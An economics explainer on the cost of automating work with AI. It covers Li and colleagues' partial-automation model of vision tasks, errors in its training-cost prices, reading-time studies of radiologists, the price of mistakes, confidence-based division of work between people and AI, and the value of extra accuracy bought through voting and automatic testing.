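Li and colleagues measure the work by how much cross-entropy loss it removes. If half the factory's parts are defective, the loss before anyone looks at a part is 0.69. The work is finished when the loss has fallen to the level that goes with the required accuracy. The system brings it down part of the way, and the inspector does the rest:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

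H_task is the initial loss, H_AI is the AI system's loss, and H_req is the loss at the required accuracy. The ratio can't go above 1, which corresponds to full automation.

Li and colleagues used the results of their fine-tuning experiment to fit a formula that converts accuracy into loss. The table shows the formula's results for the factory, assuming a required accuracy of 99%.

| System's accuracy | Loss | Inspectors' time saved |
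|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.43 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.31 | 70% |
| 95% | 0.24 | 83% |
| 97% | 0.20 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.14 | 100% |

A system with 80% accuracy makes 20 times as many mistakes as the factory accepts, yet in this model it saves almost half the inspectors' time. The code described in the appendix calculates the starting loss with the same conversion formula, which gives 0.85 instead of 0.69. That would raise the saving to 60%.

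This division of work is easier to picture when there are many possible answers than when there are two. If a system narrows 260 equally likely species to 10, the uncertainty falls from 5.6 to 2.3 nats, so a zoologist who must be certain has 41% of the work left. But if an inspector has to decide whether a part is defective or not, and learns that it is 80% likely to be defective, the inspector still has to look at it.

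### Where the firm stops

The firm first works out the cheapest way to reach each possible accuracy. The mix is cheapest when the last dollar spent on each of photographs, training steps and model size (including the extra inference) reduces the loss by the same amount. If another dollar spent on photographs would reduce the loss by more than another dollar spent on training, the firm should buy more photographs and train less.

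Then the firm compares the cost of a little more accuracy with the wages it would save. Each equal cut in loss saves the same amount. For example, a group of factories that inspects 40 million parts a year, four times as many as the single factory, would pay its inspectors about $7.6 million over five years. The inspectors reduce the loss by 0.55, from 0.69 to 0.14, so each cut of 0.01 saves about $138,000. But each further cut costs more than the one before.

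The group should automate fully if each cut in error needed to reach the required accuracy costs less than it saves. If a cut would cost more than it saves before that point, the group should stop there and keep some inspectors. If even the best of these systems would save less than its total cost, including the engineers, the group should build nothing. The single factory is in this position because its inspectors cost $1.9 million over five years, while engineering alone costs $3.5 million.

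The firm never goes beyond the required accuracy, because saved labour is the only benefit in the model and higher accuracy would save no more of it.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues publish prices that cover five years. Engineering costs $3,486,090, each labelled example costs $6.19, and training costs $3.83 × 10^−6 per parameter per step. The costs below apply these prices to the small and medium bundles of inputs from their elasticity calculations. They exclude inference, which adds very little.

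| | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Engineering | $3.49 million | $3.49 million |
| Data | $0.15 million | $0.62 million |
| Training | $0.19 million | $19.15 million |
| Total | $3.8 million | $23.3 million |
| Labour saved, 2 classes | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Labour saved, 500 classes | 35.1% | 75.1% |

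Upgrading to the medium model costs an extra $19.4 million, almost all of it for training, because the model has 20 times as many parameters as the smaller one and trains for five times as many steps. With two classes, the upgrade saves another 10.7% of the labour, so it pays for itself only if the labour costs more than about $180 million over five years. With 500 classes, it saves another 40%, and the threshold is about $49 million.

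A firm with a two-class task would build neither system if its labour cost less than about $4.8 million over five years. If its labour cost between $4.8 million and $180 million, it would build the small system and keep people for a fifth of the work. Most firms that automate would then automate only part of the task, as Li and colleagues describe.

The example exaggerates the cost of the upgrade because neither bundle is the cheapest way to reach its accuracy. In the medium bundle for two classes, a dollar spent on photographs would reduce the loss about 13 times as much as a dollar spent on training steps. According to the fitted law, a firm could reach the same loss for about $11.4 million instead of $23.3 million by using about 400,000 photographs, a model of 1 million parameters and 1.4 million training steps. The small bundle is already close to the cheapest mix. With the cheapest mix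 at both levels, the upgrade would be worthwhile from about $70 million in labour costs.

The percentages in the table also assume a required loss of zero, which few employers ask for. With two classes, the small bundle has a loss of about 0.14, or roughly 99% accuracy by Li and colleagues' conversion. A factory that requires 99% accuracy would already have fully automated the task with the small bundle, so the medium system would save it no further labour. The assumption matters much less with 500 classes. At a required accuracy of 95%, the two systems save 37% and 78% of the labour, close to the published figures.

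### What does training really cost?

The mismatch between the published training price and the chip speed greatly affects this example. Li and colleagues calculate the price by multiplying the calculations in one training step by the number of training runs and the price of chip time, then dividing by chip speed. With the hourly speed they list, the price is $8.5 × 10^−5 per parameter per step, 22 times the published price.

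The hourly speed is probably a mistake, because Li and colleagues took the figure from Svanberg and colleagues, who use it as a speed per second. Correcting this lowers the price to $2.4 × 10^−8, about 1/160 of the published price.

| Training price | Small system | Medium system | Upgrade pays above, 2 classes | Upgrade pays above, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $3.8 million | $23.3 million | $180 million | $49 million |
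| Recomputed, speed per hour | $7.9 million | $430 million | $3.9 billion | $1.06 billion |
| Recomputed, speed per second | $3.6 million | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | $1.5 million |

If the speed is per second, the upgrade costs only about $580,000, most of it for photographs. A firm with a 500-class task would then never choose the small system, because any firm with enough labour to justify building a system would do better with the medium one.

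The price of training can also determine whether full or partial automation is cheaper. Suppose the group of factories requires 99% accuracy and buys the cheapest mix of inputs under the fitted law, extrapolated beyond the number of images in the experiment. Full automation costs about $3.7 million at the published price and about $3.5 million with the speed per second. In both cases it is the cheapest choice, well below the inspectors' $7.6 million. With the speed per hour, full automation would cost about $6.5 million. Partial automation would then be cheaper, because a system with just under 97% accuracy saves 89% of the inspectors' time and brings the total cost, including the remaining wages, to about $5 million.

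Even the lowest of the three prices may be too high, because the formula counts every parameter once for each of the 65,536 pixels in a picture. Li and colleagues' model first groups the pixels into patches, so it does far less computation than that.

They also assume that engineers do 1,000 training runs during development to try out different settings. These runs account for 98% of the training cost. A developer who needed only 20 would pay about 4% as much for training over the five years.

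It isn't clear which price the code behind the national estimates used. If it used the hourly price, the estimates greatly overstate the cost of high accuracy and probably overstate the amount of partial automation.

### Does work time fall with uncertainty?

The saving from partial automation depends on the assumption that people's work time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to remove. Li and colleagues support this mainly with the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from experiments in which people respond as fast as they can to one of several signals. They also cite studies of reading times and of choices between two options.

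The original data are a long way from most jobs. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces them to experiments that the German philosopher Merkel ran in 1885. Each participant rested ten fingers on ten keys, saw a numeral and lifted the matching finger. William Hick later noticed that the response time rose with the logarithm of the number of choices, and Ray Hyman extended the work. The modern form of the law is:

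time = T0 + b × uncertainty

Some studies have found that b is only 30 to 40 milliseconds per bit, according to *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers. The factory's inspectors take five seconds to sort a part into one of two categories, more than 100 times as long. They presumably spend most of that time searching the surface for a flaw, which the experiments with keys didn't require.

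The constant T0 is a bigger problem for the model. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* describes it as the time needed to sense the signal, make a minimal decision and move. Help with the decision can't remove it, and Li and colleagues leave it out. Suppose an inspector spends two of the five seconds per part bringing up the next part and entering a verdict. A system with 95% accuracy, which removes 83% of the uncertainty, would then save only 83% of the other three seconds, or half the total. Full automation would still save all five. The step from 95% to 99% accuracy would therefore save half of the inspectors' time instead of 17%, which makes it worth three times as much.

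Practice may weaken the link further. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people took the same time to choose no matter how many options they had. Inspectors and radiologists are also well practised, having made the same kind of judgement thousands of times. Psychologists also disagree about why the law holds. One critic quoted in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* objects that information theory is about coding long messages efficiently, while the people in these experiments see one signal at a time.

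Measurements from hospitals are closer to the decision a firm faces. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 chest X-rays in late 2021, over two months with results from a commercial AI system and two months without. With the AI, the average reading time fell 10%, from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. When the AI found nothing abnormal, the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it flagged an abnormality, the time was about the same (18.6 seconds with the AI and 18.4 without).

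The study didn't measure how much uncertainty the AI removed, so it can't test strict proportionality. If few X-rays show disease, a flag may even make a radiologist less certain, because it can raise the chance of disease from very low to nearly even. Averaged over all X-rays, though, a useful AI system should reduce uncertainty, and a 10% saving suggests that most of the reading time depends on something other than uncertainty. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports a similar pattern in mammography, where AI shortened reading times for normal mammograms and slightly lengthened them for abnormal ones.

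Even clear cases take time if someone has to check them. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tagged examinations were probably easier anyway, and the researchers couldn't time radiologists working without the AI. The tagged examinations made up 57% of the total, so leaving them unread would have saved about 43% of the reading time.

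The model also assumes that people continue from exactly where the system stops. Li and colleagues cite research in which radiologists made too little use of AI predictions, as some of the Siemens workers did. A worker who ignores the system's answer has to remove all the uncertainty again. For these reasons, r is better read as an upper estimate of the time saved when a person still looks at every case. It may be more accurate when the system handles some cases without a person, because this also eliminates the fixed time for those cases.

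### How much vision work would firms automate?

Li and colleagues applied their model to the 420 vision tasks from the 2024 study, using newer wage data and a separate system for each decision within a task. They then varied how many workers could share a system.

| Who shares one system | Vision-task pay automated |
|---|---|
| Workers in one firm | 10.8% |
| An industry group | 96.7% |
| A subsector | 98.3% |
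| A sector | 99.1% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% |

These percentages count only the pay for the visual part of each task. At firm level, 8.4 of the 10.8 points come from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most firms are tiny. The few firms that automate are large enough to employ a sizeable share of workers.

The 2024 study found that 23% of vision-task pay was worth automating within single firms. Adding partial automation as an option can't reduce the number of tasks worth automating, although a firm might now automate only part of a task it would otherwise automate fully. The lower figure probably comes mostly from higher assumed costs, including more frequent data collection, eight opinions per example and 1,000 training runs during development.

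Sharing a system within an industry group raises the automated share almost ninefold, while all further sharing adds only three percentage points. An industry group is a fairly narrow category in the US government's classification of businesses, so a supplier wouldn't have to serve the whole economy to get most of the benefit.

Airport security screening shows how the complexity of the work affects the result when an industry group shares each system. Screeners spend about 24% of their time on vision tasks, such as checking X-ray images of bags. Most of these tasks involve two or three decisions with no more than 15 possible answers. In the model, nearly all of this work is automated, almost entirely through full automation. However, one of the inputs must be wrong, because Li and colleagues list only one possible answer for spotting dangerous people whose pictures hang at checkpoints, which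 would leave nothing to decide.

Zoologists and wildlife biologists spend about 13% of their time on two vision tasks. The model automates less than half of that work and neither task fully, and its results for the two tasks are very different.

| Zoologists' task | Decisions | Possible answers to each | Share of the task automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and classifying animals | 1 | 260 | 72% |
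| Estimating plant and wildlife populations | 10 | 251 | 12% |

The gap comes from the number of decisions, since the number of possible answers is almost the same. The second task involves ten decisions, and the model assumes the firm collects data and trains a separate system for each. It also divides the allowed error among them, so every system has to be more accurate. One system could probably learn to recognise many species and be used for several of these decisions, which would make the second task cheaper than it is in the model.

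Li and colleagues attribute the contrast between the occupations to complexity and the need for human judgement. The number of workers matters too, because a large occupation can spread the same costs over more wages. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of workers from the effects of complexity and judgement.

### Is partial automation the long-run outcome?

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is "often the economically rational long-run outcome", but their estimates support this only if each firm builds its own systems. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8% of vision-task pay and partial automation for 3.8%.

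In the model, if twice as many parts pass through a system, each cut in loss saves twice as much labour, while the cost of data and training stays the same. So if the required accuracy can be reached at a finite cost, some volume of work is large enough to justify paying for it. With the hourly chip speed, the group that inspects 40 million parts a year stops at just under 97% accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a supplier whose customers inspect more than about 250 million similar parts would pay for 99%.

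Tasks partially automated within a shared system are also fairly close to fully automated. At the industry-group level, they are 93.4% automated on average, and nearly all are above 90%.

Partial automation could still last a long time in particular industries if firms remain unable or unwilling to share systems. Full automation would also be impossible at any scale if the lowest achievable error rate were above the required one. Li and colleagues emphasise a different reason for partial automation, the rising cost of accuracy, but in their model a large enough market would justify that cost for almost all vision work.

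Their conclusion is better supported for whole jobs than for single tasks. In the model, even economy-wide systems would automate work worth less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual. The airport screeners would still have three quarters of their work left after nearly all their vision tasks were automated. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that replacing one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in Norway would halve the screen-reading work but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

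The effect of partial automation on the demand for human labour depends on another assumption. Li and colleagues hold the amount of work fixed and treat people and AI as perfect substitutes, so each hour the system saves removes an hour of paid labour. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) instead models tasks whose steps complement one another. Automating some steps then raises the demand for people in the others, and human labour becomes the bottleneck. Demand for people falls only once the whole task is automated. For example, if cheaper inspection won the factory more orders, it might need more people to repair the parts the camera rejects.

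## What is an extra point of accuracy worth?

A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, and mistakes cost money. Li and colleagues leave this out of their model, which counts only the labour saved. The missing benefit is roughly:

yearly value of fewer mistakes = decisions per year × fall in the error rate × cost of one mistake

The metal-parts factory makes 10 million decisions a year, so one extra percentage point of accuracy prevents 100,000 mistakes a year. If each mistake costs more than $4.17, the extra point is worth more than the $417,000 the factory pays its inspectors.

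### The price of a mistake

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of error as the amount a firm would pay to avoid a single mistake. They suggest about $1 for a search engine on a shopping site. For a medical diagnosis, they estimate the price from malpractice lawsuits, which cost about $500,000 on average. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of lawsuits follow a real error. About one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 therefore ends in a lawsuit, so the price is $333 per mistake. They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000, so the estimate is rough.

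Suppose the shop and a hospital each handle a million cases a year, and each could raise its system's accuracy from 95% to 96%. Each would avoid 10,000 mistakes a year, which is worth $10,000 to the shop and $3.3 million to the hospital. If the improvement cost $500,000 a year, only the hospital should buy it.

The hospital's figure leaves out most of the harm. For every wrong diagnosis that ends in a lawsuit, about 1,499 cost the hospital nothing in damages, though some hurt patients badly. A hospital that considered only its legal bills would therefore spend too little on accuracy.

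The factory can also work backwards to calculate how much a mistake must cost before the next point of accuracy pays for itself. The table uses the five-year data costs from the 2024 model, whose steep formula is an extrapolation above 95% accuracy.

| Improvement | Extra cost over five years | Pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 96% | $50,000 | 11 cents |
| 96% to 97% | $590,000 | $1.30 |
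| 97% to 98% | $18 million | $40 |

The factory should stop raising accuracy at about 97% if a bad part costs $5 to replace, but even 98% may be far too low if a bad part can cause a brake failure.

Accuracy is much cheaper for a firm that can buy it ready-made. Zellinger and Thomson compared six language models on 500 hard mathematics questions. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others but made far fewer mistakes, and on average they were the better buy if a mistake cost more than 20 cents. The paper's abstract gives an even lower threshold of one cent. A mistake that takes someone five minutes to redo costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually choose the most capable model available.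 Their advice suits a firm that pays by the question, but not one that has to spend millions on labelled data to gain another point.

### Tasks with many steps

When a task has many steps, the value of an extra point depends on how accurate the system already is. The table shows this for the truck driver's 20-item vehicle check, again assuming independent mistakes.

| Accuracy on each item | Whole check right |
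|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 96% | 44% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.75% | 95% |

Raising accuracy on every item from 95% to 96% makes 8 more checks in 100 fully correct, while raising it from 98% to 99% makes 15 more fully correct. Each point is therefore worth more as accuracy rises, so a firm that looked only at the rising cost might stop improving accuracy too early. The effect is weaker if a check with one mistake is still useful, or if someone catches the mistake later.

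A firm is unlikely to eliminate mistakes on very long tasks through training alone. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) examines a puzzle with just over a million moves. To have a 95% chance of solving it perfectly, a system would need to average no more than about one mistake in 20 million moves, so it has to correct mistakes as it goes.

Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and gives the example of a cook, who has to follow every step in a recipe.

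*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, the quality of the product is the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task with a quality of only 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and the result is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The product improves even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did, so a firm can gain by adopting a system less accurate than its workers.

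Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. Workers can earn more under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Forecasts that add up each task's exposure to AI would then overstate how many people AI displaces.

The order of the steps matters too. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps as one block. Making it better at a single step may achieve nothing until it is good enough for a longer block to be worthwhile. In line with the model, Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the one next to it, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it lie far apart.

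### Sorting cases by confidence

A firm can also reduce its mistakes without a more accurate model. Suppose the factory's system is 95% accurate overall and gives a reliable confidence score for each part. It is wrong on 0.5% of the four fifths of parts with high scores and on 23% of the rest. If the factory sends the low-scoring fifth to inspectors who misjudge 1% of them, the combined error rate falls from 5% to 0.6%. Another system with 95% accuracy might give every part the same score, which would not help the factory choose which parts to inspect.

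Zellinger and Thomson's framework includes a price of abstention, the cost of having the system decline to answer. For the factory that is the 4 cents it pays an inspector to look at a part. The system should decide alone whenever:

(system's chance of error − inspector's chance of error) × price of a mistake < cost of the inspector

If human inspectors make no errors and a mistake costs $2, the system should handle only the parts on which its chance of error is below about 2%. If a mistake costs $40, the limit falls to 0.1%, and far more parts go to people.

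How well a model detects its own mistakes can matter more than how often it is right. Zellinger and Thomson tested pairs of language models in which the first passed its doubtful questions to a stronger one. Most pairs did worse than the stronger model alone once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. The exception was the pair that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed poorly by itself but was the best at detecting its own mistakes. That pair was the better choice in most cases, even when a mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its results look slightly better than they were.

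### What people do with AI predictions

Instead of dividing the cases, a firm could show a person the AI's prediction for each one. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had the radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They then compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

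The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average and slowed them by about 4%. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, also made the radiologists more accurate.

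Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A reader who combined the two opinions correctly would have beaten 86% of the radiologists.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, pricing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. That division would reduce the harm from mistakes and halve the cost of radiologists' time, compared with radiologists working alone.

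Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested such a division directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a revised version of a 2025 paper. They asked members of the US public to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

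In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability on the screen. When that probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers used this pattern to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on 2,000 new participants. The table counts no human time for statements the AI decides alone.

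| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI if confident, otherwise people alone | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Sorting the statements gave the best accuracy and took about a third of the time people needed alone. Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful statements added almost nothing, because the probability carries little information when the AI is unsure. Where the law or the public requires a person to make every decision, however, showing the probability still raises accuracy by 3.4 points.

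The participants' main fault was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They were also amateurs, and only slightly more accurate than someone who answered "true" every time (65%), so professional fact-checkers might deserve a larger share of the cases.

People add less accuracy when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues combined the first-stage results with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. They estimate that the best division of work between people and the model would still send 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. At $30 an hour, people would cost about $15 for each mistake they prevented, compared with about $7 when they worked with GPT-4o. A firm that loses $10 from each mistake should therefore keep its fact-checkers if it uses GPT-4o, but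 not if it uses GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cost of checking

All these savings depend on letting the system decide some cases without a person. If someone has to check every answer, the time saved on each one is:

time saved = time to do the work − time to check it − (error rate × time to redo it)

Suppose a report takes an hour to write and five minutes to check, and a person rewrites any report the AI system gets wrong. A system that gets 10% of reports wrong saves 49 minutes per report, and one that gets 1% wrong saves 54. If checking takes 55 minutes, because the reader has to go back to all the sources, the first system loses a minute and the second saves four. Even a perfect system would save only five minutes until the firm trusted it enough to stop checking, and then it would save the full hour. In the factory, checking the camera's result takes as long as inspecting the part without the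 camera, because someone has to look at the part again.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating work falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying that work falls much less because it depends on human time. They note that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, firms will be tempted to release unchecked work, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk. Having one AI check another may give false confidence if both have the same blind spots.

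The argument is theoretical, and it is strongest for work where each answer needs its own check. The factory, by contrast, can test its system on a sample of parts and then leave it to run with occasional spot checks. It needs a larger sample when the system exceeds the standard by a smaller margin. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a bound on the number of expert checks that rises with the inverse square of this margin, so the bound is 25 times as high when the margin is one fifth as wide.

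This gives a firm a reason to buy more accuracy than it requires. Suppose the standard is 99% and the firm wants the measured accuracy to exceed it by two standard errors. A system with 99.5% accuracy needs about 800 test cases, and one with 99.1% needs about 36,000. The second system's margin over the standard is one-fifth as large, which alone multiplies the number of cases by 25, and its higher error rate makes the results noisier, which raises the number further. If each test case is an X-ray that needs $133 of doctors' opinions, testing costs about $106,000 for the first system and $4.7 million for the second.

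### Accuracy above the human level

It makes sense to stop at the workers' level of accuracy only if the remaining mistakes cost little. In the fact-checking task, GPT-5.6 Sol would make about 175 fewer mistakes per 1,000 statements than people working alone and save about 13 hours of work, worth $400 at $30 an hour. If a mistake costs more than about $2.30, the gain in accuracy is worth more than the saved wages. An economic model that counts only wages would then miss over half the benefit and could wrongly predict that a firm with few statements to check would not automate.

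The firm that pays for higher accuracy doesn't always get the benefit. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but much of the benefit goes to pedestrians and people in other cars. The company has too little reason to improve beyond the human level unless customers, insurers or courts make it pay for the harm it causes or reward it for the harm it avoids.

Accuracy above the human level is also hard to measure, because people usually supply the answers used for grading. Agarwal and colleagues rechecked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official verdict and found that the verdict was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that sample is typical, the model's true error rate is between 5% and 6% instead of 13.6%, and people may sometimes seem to beat it only because they make the same mistakes as the official verdicts.

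## What changes when accuracy is bought with more computing per answer?

In the MIT models, a firm pays for most of its accuracy before the system makes its first decision. A firm can also leave the model unchanged and spend more on each answer. It can let the model reason longer by writing out more intermediate steps, ask for several answers and take the most common one, or keep asking until an answer passes a test. The Oxford researcher Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a similar shift among AI developers, from using more compute to train models to using more to run them.

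### A charge for every answer

A single answer can be very cheap. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use in experiments to make people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and typing out distorted text. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, got 78% right at an average cost of $0.03 for 20 attempts at a task, or about 0.15 cents an answer. The two best models got 82.5% right for up to 1.25 cents an answer, so they made a fifth fewer mistakes for up to eight times the price. At the top price, the extra accuracy is worth paying for if a mistake costs more than about 24 cents.

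Belotti and colleagues allowed each model only 2,048 tokens per answer, including reasoning, and marked anything longer as wrong. Their results therefore give the price of short answers but don't measure how much longer reasoning could improve accuracy.

If the metal-parts factory could also get a verdict for 0.15 cents, asking once about each of its 10 million parts would cost $15,000 a year and asking five times would cost $75,000, compared with $417,000 for its inspectors. A factory with a tenth of the volume would pay a tenth of each sum, so the comparison with wages would be the same. When a firm buys accuracy by the answer, accuracy no longer requires a minimum scale. The small factory would still have to install the camera and connect the software, and engineering was already the main obstacle for small firms in the 2024 model.

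Very large users may do better to pay for training. Under the steep data formula, raising accuracy from 97% to 98% costs $18 million over five years, equivalent to five yearly payments of $3.96 million at the 2024 model's 5% discount rate. If four extra answers per part, costing 0.6 cents in total, achieved the same gain, they would be cheaper for any factory that makes fewer than about 660 million parts a year.

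### Voting

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. If it gives five answers to a yes-or-no question and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least three answers are wrong:

error = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Using five times as much computing per answer has cut the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. To get the same cut from more training data, a firm would need about 140 times as many examples if the data exponent were 0.5.

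The calculation changes when the answers share mistakes. The middle column of the table shows the results if the system always misjudges the same 2% of parts and makes its other mistakes at random.

| Answers per part | Error, all mistakes independent | Error, 2% of parts always misjudged | Error, all mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 10% |
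| 7 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% | 10% |

Shared mistakes set a minimum error rate that more votes cannot reduce. Voting can also lower accuracy, because it favors whatever the model answers most often. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some yes-or-no questions, a vote of five is right 32% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. If a model counts the zeros correctly in 30% of attempts, the correct count can still win the vote if the wrong counts are scattered.

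The factory's fine-tuned classifier would normally gain nothing from voting over repeated runs, because it gives the same result for the same photograph. The factory could photograph each part from several angles, or train several different models, which would bring back a fixed cost. Neither would help with a flaw that the camera can't capture.

### Testing the answers

A reliable automatic test improves accuracy more than a vote does for the same number of attempts. If the test accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, a system that is right 90% of the time fails only when all its attempts are wrong. Three attempts cut the error rate to 0.1%, about the same as a majority vote among nine. A system that is right one time in ten needs ten attempts on average, and 44 attempts give it a 99% chance of success. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If the model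 can never solve a certain problem, more attempts add cost without improving accuracy.

Few tests are perfect. Suppose a test accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 20, and the system keeps trying until an answer passes. A system that is right 90% of the time then has a final error rate of about 0.6%, but one that is right 10% of the time has a rate of 31%, because it gives the test many more wrong answers for each right one. A weak system therefore needs a much stricter test than a good one to reach the same error rate. Software can often check computer programs and mathematical proofs this strictly. If only a person can check the answer, each extra attempt takes human time as well as computing.

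### The cost of a successful answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and accuracy in one number:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance that it succeeds

If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a right answer costs 40 cents on average. A model that costs more per attempt can therefore be cheaper per right answer. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, the average cost of a right answer was $2.03 with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and $14.01 with GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning. Both figures assume that a human expert does any problem on which the expert is cheaper than the model.

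Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting, and asking a model to criticise and revise its own work, rarely justified their cost. For voting, that result is likely given the formula. Three answers cost three times as much as one, but if their mistakes are independent, voting raises a 90% success rate only to 97%. The cost of a right answer therefore rises from 1.1 to 3.1 times the price of a single attempt.

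But the formula assumes that someone notices a wrong answer at no cost and tries again. In the factory, a wrong answer means a customer gets a bad part. The firm should then minimise the price of the answers plus the expected cost of the remaining mistakes. At 1 cent per answer and $2 per mistake, the total is 21 cents with one answer per part and 6.7 cents with five, which is the lowest possible total if mistakes are independent. At $40 per mistake, twenty times as much, the best number of answers only about doubles, to 11.

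### A million steps without a mistake

Repeating a whole task until it succeeds becomes impractical when the task is long. *Agent economics*, a rough model of the cost of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, the half-life. The cost per success then rises exponentially with the task's length, while the cost of a human worker rises only in proportion to it. If the agent costs a hundredth as much per hour as a person, it is cheaper for tasks of up to 6.6 half-lives. Cutting the agent's hourly cost to a tenth of that adds only 3.3 half-lives to this limit.

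A firm can avoid this by correcting mistakes at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers called a language model separately for every move, giving it the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and asking for the next move and the new position.

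The software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the chance of choosing wrongly is:

error = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

When each answer is 90% accurate and the software stops at a lead of three, the error rate is 0.14% and the software needs 3.7 answers on average. The error rate is lower than with a fixed vote of seven, and the software needs only about half as many answers because most cases are settled after three.

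The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. With a lead of three, the system made every move correctly. At that error rate, a 95% chance of a perfect result requires a lead of two for a thousand moves, three for a million and four for a billion. The total cost therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, s, in proportion to s × ln(s).

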